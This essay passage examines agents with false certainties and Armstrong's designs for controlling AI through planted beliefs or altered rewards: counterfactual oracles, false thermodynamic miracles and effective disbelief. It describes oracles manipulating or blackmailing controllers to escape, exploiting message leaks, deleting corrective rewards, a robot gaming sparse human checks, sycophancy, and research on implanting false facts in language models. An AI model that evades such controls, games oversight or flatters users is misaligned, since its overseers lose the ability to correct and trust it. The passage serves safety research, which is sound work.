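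Recent theoretical work has widened the range of agents that can predict correctly, but it has not removed this problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that treat themselves as part of the world and predict their own actions as well as their observations. If the true world is among an agent's hypotheses, its predictions converge to the truth. Several such agents together approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each does what is best according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs could still be wrong about actions that nobody takes. *Self-AIXI*, a version of AIXI that relies on predictions of its own behaviour instead of planning ahead, raises a similar difficulty. Its original analysis required the agent to be "reasonable off-policy". *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form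 (Un)Known Games* (2025) calls this condition slightly unnatural and notes that nobody has shown it holds for any combination of strategies and environments.

Exploration is also less useful if all the agent's hypotheses are wrong. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) examines *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to their current probabilities, and acts as if it were true. In one case, the agent has two false hypotheses, a different action is best under each, and taking either action produces data that favour the corresponding hypothesis. The agent ends up committed to one of the two hypotheses by chance.

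### When acting on a false belief makes it worse

An agent that is certain of something false can also change the world it is learning about. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) models a person who is certain that they have more ability than they do. Like the denier, this person gives the truth a probability of zero. They use Bayes' rule to infer how good their circumstances are from how well they perform.

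A simplified version of one of their examples shows what goes wrong. A manager decides how much freedom to give a team, and the right amount equals the team's quality. Average output is

ability + quality − 0.8 × |freedom − quality|

The manager's ability and the team's quality are both 0, so the best possible output is 0. The manager at first correctly believes that the team's quality is 0, but is certain that their own ability is 1. They keep each policy long enough to learn its average output, then revise their opinion of the team.

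| Stage | Believed quality of the team | Output the manager expects | Output the manager gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| After one revision | −0.56 | 0.44 | −0.44 |
| After two revisions | −1.05 | −0.05 | −0.84 |
| After three revisions | −1.49 | −0.49 | −1.19 |
| In the long run | −5 | −4 | −4 |

The first results are disappointing, and the manager can only blame the team. The manager then gives the team less freedom, which lowers output further and seems to confirm that the team is bad. If the manager had been unable to change the policy, their opinion of the team would have stopped falling at −0.56 and output would have stayed at 0.

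By the end, the manager's forecasts are correct, but their decisions are at their worst. Heidhues and colleagues call this a *stable belief*, because average output is exactly what the manager expects, so the manager has no reason to reconsider. Heidhues and colleagues show that the manager would even pass a statistical test comparing the random errors they infer with the true ones. So accurate predictions are not enough to show that an agent has recovered.

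The damage is greater when good decisions matter more. If the penalty for the wrong amount of freedom rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the manager's estimate of the team's quality falls to −10 instead of −5. Underconfidence is much less harmful. A manager who is certain that their ability is −1 overrates the team at first and gives it too much freedom, but the poor results correct part of the mistake. The manager settles on a team quality of 0.56 and an output of −0.44.

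The false certainty does no lasting harm if ability and circumstances affect output only in combination. Suppose output depends on the manager's effort and on the total of the manager's ability and the team's quality. A manager who overrates their own ability by 1 will underrate the team by 1, get the total right, and choose the right effort. Similarly, a denier that believes in a one-off miracle is wrong about Oswald's aim and about why the president died, but the two errors cancel out in nearly everything it expects to see afterwards.

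A denier that still believes in a conspiracy may be more like the first manager. If it supervises the Dallas police and treats them as forgers, officers may become guarded and stop volunteering information, which it will take as further evidence of a plot. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* offers some support for the general mechanism. In its laboratory study, letting biased participants experiment and gather new information did not improve their beliefs, and in some cases made them worse.

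Economists call the end points of such learning *Berk–Nash equilibria*. In such an equilibrium, the agent takes the best action given its beliefs, and its beliefs fit the data from that action as well as its hypotheses allow. But an agent may never reach one. *Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017) describes a seller who considers two demand curves, both wrong, and can charge a low, middle or high price. At the high price, the seller expects a profit of 1 if the first curve is right and −3 if the second is. The actual average is −1.3, which is closer to −3, so the seller comes to favour the second curve, under which the low price is best. At the low price, the results fit the first curve better by the same margin. The seller learns nothing at the middle price, because both curves predict the same profit there. An impatient seller eventually settles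 on the middle price, but a patient one values information too highly to do so and switches between high and low for ever.

A population may be able to drop a false certainty that a single Bayesian agent cannot. Fudenberg and Lanzani (2020), in *Which misspecifications persist?*, suppose that each generation learns from the results of the one before, and that models leading to better actions spread. A few people then adopt a model that allows more possibilities. They may explain the existing data better, choose better actions and become more numerous. Or they may try something new that works badly for them but shows everyone else that a different action would give better results. The new model can also fail to spread, because a model that fits the data better sometimes leads to a worse action.

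Beliefs that exactly match the data from the actions people take survive every such challenge, because a broader model can't explain those data any better. By this definition, the manager's stable belief would survive too. Fudenberg and Lanzani suggest that closed groups of similar people are more likely to keep false beliefs. People who share a model but want different things take different actions, which gives anyone with a broader model more varied data. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) considers the same question for games, where an agent's payoff also depends on what others do.

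*Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies the theory to AI systems that can give either honest answers or sycophantic ones, which tell users what they want to hear. Each kind of answer has a score for how well it is rewarded. If honesty scores 0.9 and sycophancy 0.6, an agent with a correct model settles on honesty. An agent with the wrong model that the paper studies can settle on either, because both scores are above 0.5, so it can remain sycophantic even though honesty would earn more. If both scores are below 0.5, it settles on neither and may alternate between them.

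### What recovery requires

Recovery depends on which hypotheses the agent allows. Armstrong instead made it depend on the world being "complex and stochastic enough", and wrote that a denier that finds no equivalent hypothesis will "continue to be crazy". The real world is complex and random enough, but a denier that allows only conspirators with a slip rate of at least 1 per cent never fully recovers. The drawer of coins is a very simple world, yet the trained-thrower hypothesis was enough for the denier there to predict the tosses well.

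Randomness can help if the agent believes that events can happen by chance. It then already has a hypothesis, a chance explosion, that is equivalent to the one it rules out, so nobody has to add one. But if the limit is 10^22 wrong guesses, the agent could be wrong at every opportunity for its whole existence. Armstrong's claim that the predictions "eventually" recover would then be true but of no practical use.

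A Berk–Nash equilibrium would not be enough for the predictions to recover either. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) points out that such an equilibrium requires only the best available fit, however poor, while the stricter condition of *observational consistency* requires the agent's beliefs to exactly match what it observes. The next table gives more precise conditions for different degrees of recovery.

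| What recovers | Condition |
|---|---|
| The agent always has a posterior | Its hypotheses together give positive probability to every finite sequence of evidence it could actually meet |
| Its forecasts of the next observation, on average over time | It gives a positive prior to hypotheses within any distance of the truth, however small |
| Its forecasts of the whole future | Absolute continuity for observations, which a positive prior on one equivalent hypothesis guarantees |
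| Its forecasts for actions it has not been taking | An equivalent hypothesis holds for every action, and the agent tries each action often enough to discredit the other hypotheses |

The second row assumes that the observations are independent and that distance means Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the agent gives a total prior of m to hypotheses whose divergence from the truth is at most δ. Compared with an agent that knew the true probabilities, its expected excess loss over n observations is at most

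−ln m + n × δ

This bound on excess loss, divided by n, approaches δ as n grows. If the agent gives a positive prior to hypotheses within δ, however small δ is, its average excess loss per observation must fall to zero. The denier with a uniform prior on the slip rate meets this condition without having any equivalent hypothesis. For slip rates up to one in 1,000, m and δ are both about 0.001, so the bound after 1,000 clean checks is about 7.9, and the denier's actual excess loss is 6.9.

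Armstrong's one-off miracle does well on the last row because nature behaves normally afterwards, whatever the agent does. A denier that has reached this explanation has no special reason to fear an archive or bully the police. But it must first go through a period of believing in a conspiracy, when it may have reasons to do both. If it stops investigating during that period, it will not make the checks that would have changed its mind.

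## Can a designer steer an artificial agent with a belief it cannot lose?

A designer can use such a belief to steer an agent for a while, but not forever. The denier's expectations return almost to normal because it finds other explanations for what it sees, and an agent with a planted belief can do the same. Armstrong counted this as a drawback for anyone hoping to "control the agent forever by giving it a false fact". In his own designs, the belief has to work only until contrary evidence arrives. The most developed of them change the agent's reward rather than its beliefs, so that it acts as if it believed something false.

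### Why an oracle should expect nobody to read its answer

An *oracle* is an AI system that can only answer questions. This restriction is meant to make it safe, but its answers can still change the world if people read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, warn that a capable oracle might trick, bribe or blackmail its controllers, or give answers whose side effects eventually lead to its release. They assume the worst case, in which at least one possible answer would free the oracle and earn it the maximum reward. The oracle would then give such an answer to any question.

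An oracle designed only to be accurate can also cause trouble, because its forecast can change the outcome. Suppose a company will make a profit of 6 if nobody publishes a forecast. In a simulation by Armstrong and O'Rourke, publishing one changes the profit to 70 per cent of what it would have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A forecast of 6 would then be wrong, because the profit would be 7.8. The accurate forecast is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but publishing it accounts for more than 40 per cent of that profit. An oracle that expected nobody to read its answer would forecast 6 and have no reason to manipulate anyone.

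The oracle should not believe anything else that is strange, however. Let U be the event that nobody reads the message, B any fact about the world before the oracle sends it, and A any fact about the world afterwards. The design needs

P(B | U) ≈ P(B)

while P(A | U) may differ from P(A), since the future really would be different if nobody read the message. Armstrong states the condition for the message being read, but that version is too weak if reading is almost certain. Suppose there is one chance in 10,000 that all the oracle's users are dead, and one in a billion that noise will destroy the message. Learning that somebody had read the message would hardly change the oracle's beliefs about the past. But if it assumed that nobody would read it, it would be 99.999 per cent sure that its users were dead, and it would answer their questions accordingly.

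The oracle avoids this conclusion if it assumes specifically that noise will destroy the message. The noise has nothing to do with the users' health, so the chance that they are dead stays at one in 10,000. This is why Armstrong sends messages down noisy wires or through quantum events. The noise is a scrambling point that the designer builds on purpose. It changes the future without changing the past, which is the reverse of the denier's miracle.

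The oracle's setup is also harder to get right, because the noise has to cut the future off from every realistic past, whereas the denier needs only one route from a past without an assassination to the evidence it sees. The noise need not be truly random, provided the oracle cannot work out its effects. If the oracle could predict the noise better than its designers thought, assuming that the message would be lost might lead it to a false belief about the past.

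### The false thermodynamic miracle

The same device can make an agent act as if almost anything were true. Suppose a designer is about to switch on a second AI and wants the first to act as if the second will not turn on. The second AI turns on only if it receives a particular code of 100 binary digits, and erases itself if it receives anything else. The designer sends the correct code along a wire that runs through a gas. There is a tiny chance, ε, that the gas molecules will happen to move in a way that replaces the signal with random digits. This would be a *thermodynamic miracle*, and the design assumes that the first AI cannot make one more likely.

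The designer then gives the first AI a utility function that equals a constant, c, in every world without the miracle. Nothing it does can matter to it in those worlds. In a world with the miracle, the second AI receives 100 random digits, which match the code with probability 2^-100, or about 8 × 10^-31. Suppose that preparing for the second AI to stay off has a utility of 1 if it does stay off and 0 if it does not, and that preparing for it to turn on has the reverse. The expected utilities are

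prepare for off: (1 − ε) × c + ε × (1 − 2^-100)

prepare for on: (1 − ε) × c + ε × 2^-100

The first is larger for any positive ε, so the AI prepares for the second one to stay off, even though it knows the code will almost certainly get through.

The code then arrives intact, as the AI expected. Its actions now matter only in worlds where a miracle wiped out the code and replaced it, by chance, with the same code. The second AI is on in those worlds too, so the first acts as if the second is on. With ε at 10^-20, the first AI actually assigns this coincidence a probability of about 8 × 10^-51. The miracle is called *false* because the designer knows that the signal went down the wire as normal.

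It makes sense for the AI to make preparations it expects to abandon, because nearly all the worlds in which it abandons them are ordinary ones, where the preparations make no difference to its utility. Among the worlds where they do make a difference, it has to abandon them in only one out of 2^100.

In theory the value of c does not matter, but in practice the utility in ordinary worlds would have to be constant to an extraordinary precision. Once the code has arrived, the miraculous worlds that are meant to guide the AI's choices have a total probability of 8 × 10^-51. If the AI's actions could change its utility in ordinary worlds by even 10^-40, that difference would outweigh everything at stake in the miraculous ones. Rounding could also spoil the design. If c were 1, a program using standard double-precision numbers would round the two expected utilities above to the same value and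 could not rank them. Setting c to zero avoids this rounding problem.

The designer also has to consider how people would react to a real miracle, because the AI will plan for their reaction. For example, if a garbled code would lead engineers to inspect the wire, the AI will prepare for that inspection.

### Effective disbelief

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) generalize this trick in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* and call it *effective disbelief*. The agent acts as if an event were impossible while holding correct probabilities about it. In their example, an agent that is certain a coin will land tails will bet against heads at any odds. An agent that is unsure how the coin will land will do the same if its reward is fixed whenever the coin lands heads, because losing the bet then doesn't reduce its reward.

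Let Z be the event, R the agent's ordinary reward, and π a *policy*, a rule that tells the agent what to do in every situation. An agent that disbelieves Z takes it for granted that Z will not happen, so it ranks policies by their expected reward in that case:

E[R | not Z, π]

Now take an agent that gives Z its correct probability, z, but whose reward R′ is c if Z happens and R if it does not. Its expected reward is

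E[R′ | π] = z × c + (1 − z) × E[R | not Z, π]

If no policy can change z, the first term and the factor 1 − z are the same for every policy. So as long as z is less than 1, the same policies maximize both expressions, and the two agents behave identically. This is Theorem 13 of the paper, and it still holds as evidence comes in, with z as the current probability of Z.

The theorem requires Z to be *unriggable*, meaning its probability is the same under every policy, whatever has happened so far. The next table shows what can go wrong if the agent can influence Z.

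| Plan | Probability of Z | Expected reward if Z does not happen | Expected R′ if c = 0 | Expected R′ if c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave Z alone | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Make Z less likely | 0.1 | 8 | 7.2 | 9.2 |
| Make Z more likely | 0.9 | 8 | 0.8 | 18.8 |

An agent that truly disbelieved Z would leave it alone, since 10 is more than 8. With the fixed reward, the agent interferes, in a direction that depends on c.

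Armstrong and O'Rourke apply the theorem to a robot at a concert venue. The robot gives wristbands to people old enough to drink and later serves drinks at the bar. Half the people who arrive are adults, and two thirds of people look their age. The robot can ask for identification, but it loses one point when it does. After it has decided, a human checks one person in a hundred and corrects any mistake, and the robot loses a point for each correction. At the bar, it gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without.

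The robot learns to give everybody a wristband so that it can serve them all later. This earns it 0.99 points per person on average, compared with about 0.5 for giving wristbands only to people who look old enough. The designers can correct this by setting the reward to zero whenever the human does not check (event Z), which makes the robot act as if the human always checks. When the human does check, giving a wristband to someone who looks under 18 loses a third of a point on average, while refusing loses nothing. The robot therefore refuses, even though it correctly predicts that the human will probably not check.

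The robot can also keep working after the decision, because it never learns for certain that nobody checked. If a person's wristband is still there, the human may have looked and found no mistake. If the robot could see that there had been no check, z would be 1, every policy would earn the same constant, and the robot would have no reason to prefer one action to another. A robot that truly gave Z probability zero would instead get 0/0 when it tried to update its beliefs, because it would have seen something it thought impossible.

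### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke use effective disbelief to design an oracle that is both safe and useful. Switching off an oracle before anyone reads its answer would remove its incentive to manipulate people, but also its incentive to answer well. Their *counterfactual oracle* is therefore rewarded only in rare *erasure events*, when a random process hides the answer from everybody and an automatic system later scores it against what happened. Otherwise, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before people read its answer.

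Suppose the question is what value some quantity F will have, and the score for an answer o is −(F − o)². Let m be the mean of F if an erasure happens, and v its variance. The oracle's average score in that case is

−v − (m − o)²

Nobody has read o, so it cannot affect m or v, and the oracle does best by answering m. This answer is its forecast of what will happen if the answer goes unread. In the simulation of company profits, a small neural network learned only from erased answers, and its error on them fell to zero. Its published forecasts stayed wrong because publishing them changed the profits.

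This kind of error can be useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks an oracle about future risks wants people to act on its warnings and prevent the harm, which would make the warnings false. It also describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the "planning world", the model the system uses to choose its answer.

The answers people read are only as good as the scoring of the erased answers. An oracle can predict whether a medical treatment will work only if, after an erasure, somebody tests the treatment and the scoring system receives the result. Users also cannot respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might foresee this and would then predict a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

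### Beliefs that evidence corrects and rewards that it doesn't

A reward can imitate a weaker belief as well. Suppose a designer wants an agent to treat a fair coin as if its next toss had a 2/3 chance of landing heads. The designer could give heads a prior of 2/3, or could leave the agent's beliefs alone and double all its rewards if the coin lands heads. With the doubled reward, an agent that gives heads a probability of p acts as if the probability were

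2p / (1 + p)

which is 2/3 when p is 1/2.

Armstrong pointed out that evidence corrects the prior but never the reward. In the table below, each agent first watches other tosses of the same coin, half of which land heads. The agent with the altered prior starts with a density of 2s over the coin's rate of heads, s, so it first gives heads a probability of 2/3. The agent with the doubled reward starts with a uniform prior over s.

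| Tosses seen | Heads on the next toss, altered prior | Probability the agent acts on, doubled reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 53.8% | 66.7% |
| 100 | 50.5% | 66.7% |
| 1,000 | 50.05% | 66.7% |

A designer who wants a lasting effect should therefore change the reward. Armstrong added that the two methods are equivalent only if the designer sets the probability or the utility of one event to zero. This is slightly too strong, because the designer could also double the prior of every possible world in which the next toss lands heads, whatever the coin's bias. Earlier tosses would never correct that, because they are evidence about the coin and the altered belief is about one toss. But few priors are like this, since the agent would have to think that the next toss differed from all the others for no reason it could ever discover.

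### Will the agent get round it?

The commenter V_V thought no such scheme could work. V_V argued that a clever oracle would realise that nobody builds an oracle without wanting to read its answers, and would end up like the denier, formally holding the belief but behaving as if it did not. Armstrong replied that the oracle could know every detail of its own construction without changing its behaviour, as long as the probability of the erasure stayed the same. It would know that people usually read its answers, but would not care about those cases.

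V_V answered that the oracle might still care about the wrong things. Even if noise destroyed the message, users might learn its contents by reading the oracle's mind or running an identical copy of it, for example. The oracle would then have a reason to manipulate them, even though nobody had read the message by the designers' definition.

Another commenter, gjm, argued more generally that if the method makes an agent behave exactly as if it held a belief, the agent must also do whatever that belief would lead it to do. An oracle that believed noise had destroyed its message, and then saw people responding to the message, would infer that it had leaked. An oracle with the altered reward would act as if it had inferred this too.

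Whether either problem arises before the oracle answers depends on how likely a leak is after an erasure. Suppose a manipulative answer would gain the oracle 1,000 points if it leaked, and would otherwise lose it one point for inaccuracy. The oracle will answer honestly if the chance of a leak after an erasure is below about one in 1,000. Armstrong assumed this chance would be very low. V_V thought the oracle might consider it high, and it could be high if a forgotten log file kept a copy of every answer. Making erasures rarer would not help, because the oracle's reward depends only on what happens when there is one.

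The calculation changes once the answer has visibly had an effect. Suppose the probability of a leak after an erasure is one in a billion, and the probability that people would seem to respond to an erased message by coincidence is one in 10^15. If they do seem to respond, the oracle acts as if it were 99.9999 per cent sure of a leak. As Armstrong described it, the oracle knows that the message was almost certainly not erased, but it tries to exploit the leak in case it was.

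He accepted this and concluded that he and gjm no longer disagreed. He argued that the oracle behaves as its designers want until it sees such evidence, and that they can turn it off before then. Another commenter, HungryHobo, had noticed that an oracle only needs to expect no readers while it is writing a message, and could safely learn later that people had read its earlier ones. The counterfactual oracle has this safeguard built in, because it shuts down before anyone reads its message.

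Armstrong acknowledged that an agent that has to keep working is harder to manage. One option is to change its goal when the contrary evidence arrives. The paper on indifference proposes giving the agent a *corrective reward* when this happens, equal to the most it could have expected under its old goal minus what it now expects under the new one. The agent then has nothing to gain by preparing for the change or resisting it. But it would also lose nothing by deleting the corrective reward from its own program, so Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the arrangement is unstable.

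In the last step of the exchange, gjm considered an agent whose utility is constant in every world where somebody assassinated Kennedy. Such an agent might become extremely keen to change the past. Suppose the constant is zero, the agent's utility in the other worlds is positive, and the evidence has reduced the probability of those worlds to 10^-30. If a bizarre physics experiment had one chance in 10^25 of undoing the assassination, trying it would multiply the agent's expected utility by about 100,000. Theorem 13 does not apply to this agent, because it thinks it can influence the event. If a designer needs an event the agent cannot rig, even a past event is safe only if the agent also gives zero probability to physics that could alter it.

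### False facts in language models

Researchers have recently implanted false facts in language models. Their results bear on Armstrong's argument only by analogy, because these models never assign a probability of exactly zero and do not learn by Bayes' rule.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on thousands of invented documents that presented a false claim as true. They measured the depth of belief by testing whether a model used the claim in related tasks, defended it when challenged, and represented it internally much as it represented true statements. Models mostly kept their belief in plausible falsehoods, and longer reasoning barely weakened it. Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were brittle. For example, one model used an inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a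 text that stated it.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model to accept whatever fact its prompt supplied. After training on 10,000 facts, the model treated new ones as its own knowledge in 86 per cent of answers to simple questions, up from 9 per cent. But it gave up these facts more easily under pressure than models trained on one fact each.

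A shallow belief may also be more dangerous than a deep one. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) found that models which asserted a falsehood while internally still favouring the truth gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions. For 11 of 12 facts, training a model on a coherent story in which the falsehood was true did less harm than instructing it to assert the falsehood.
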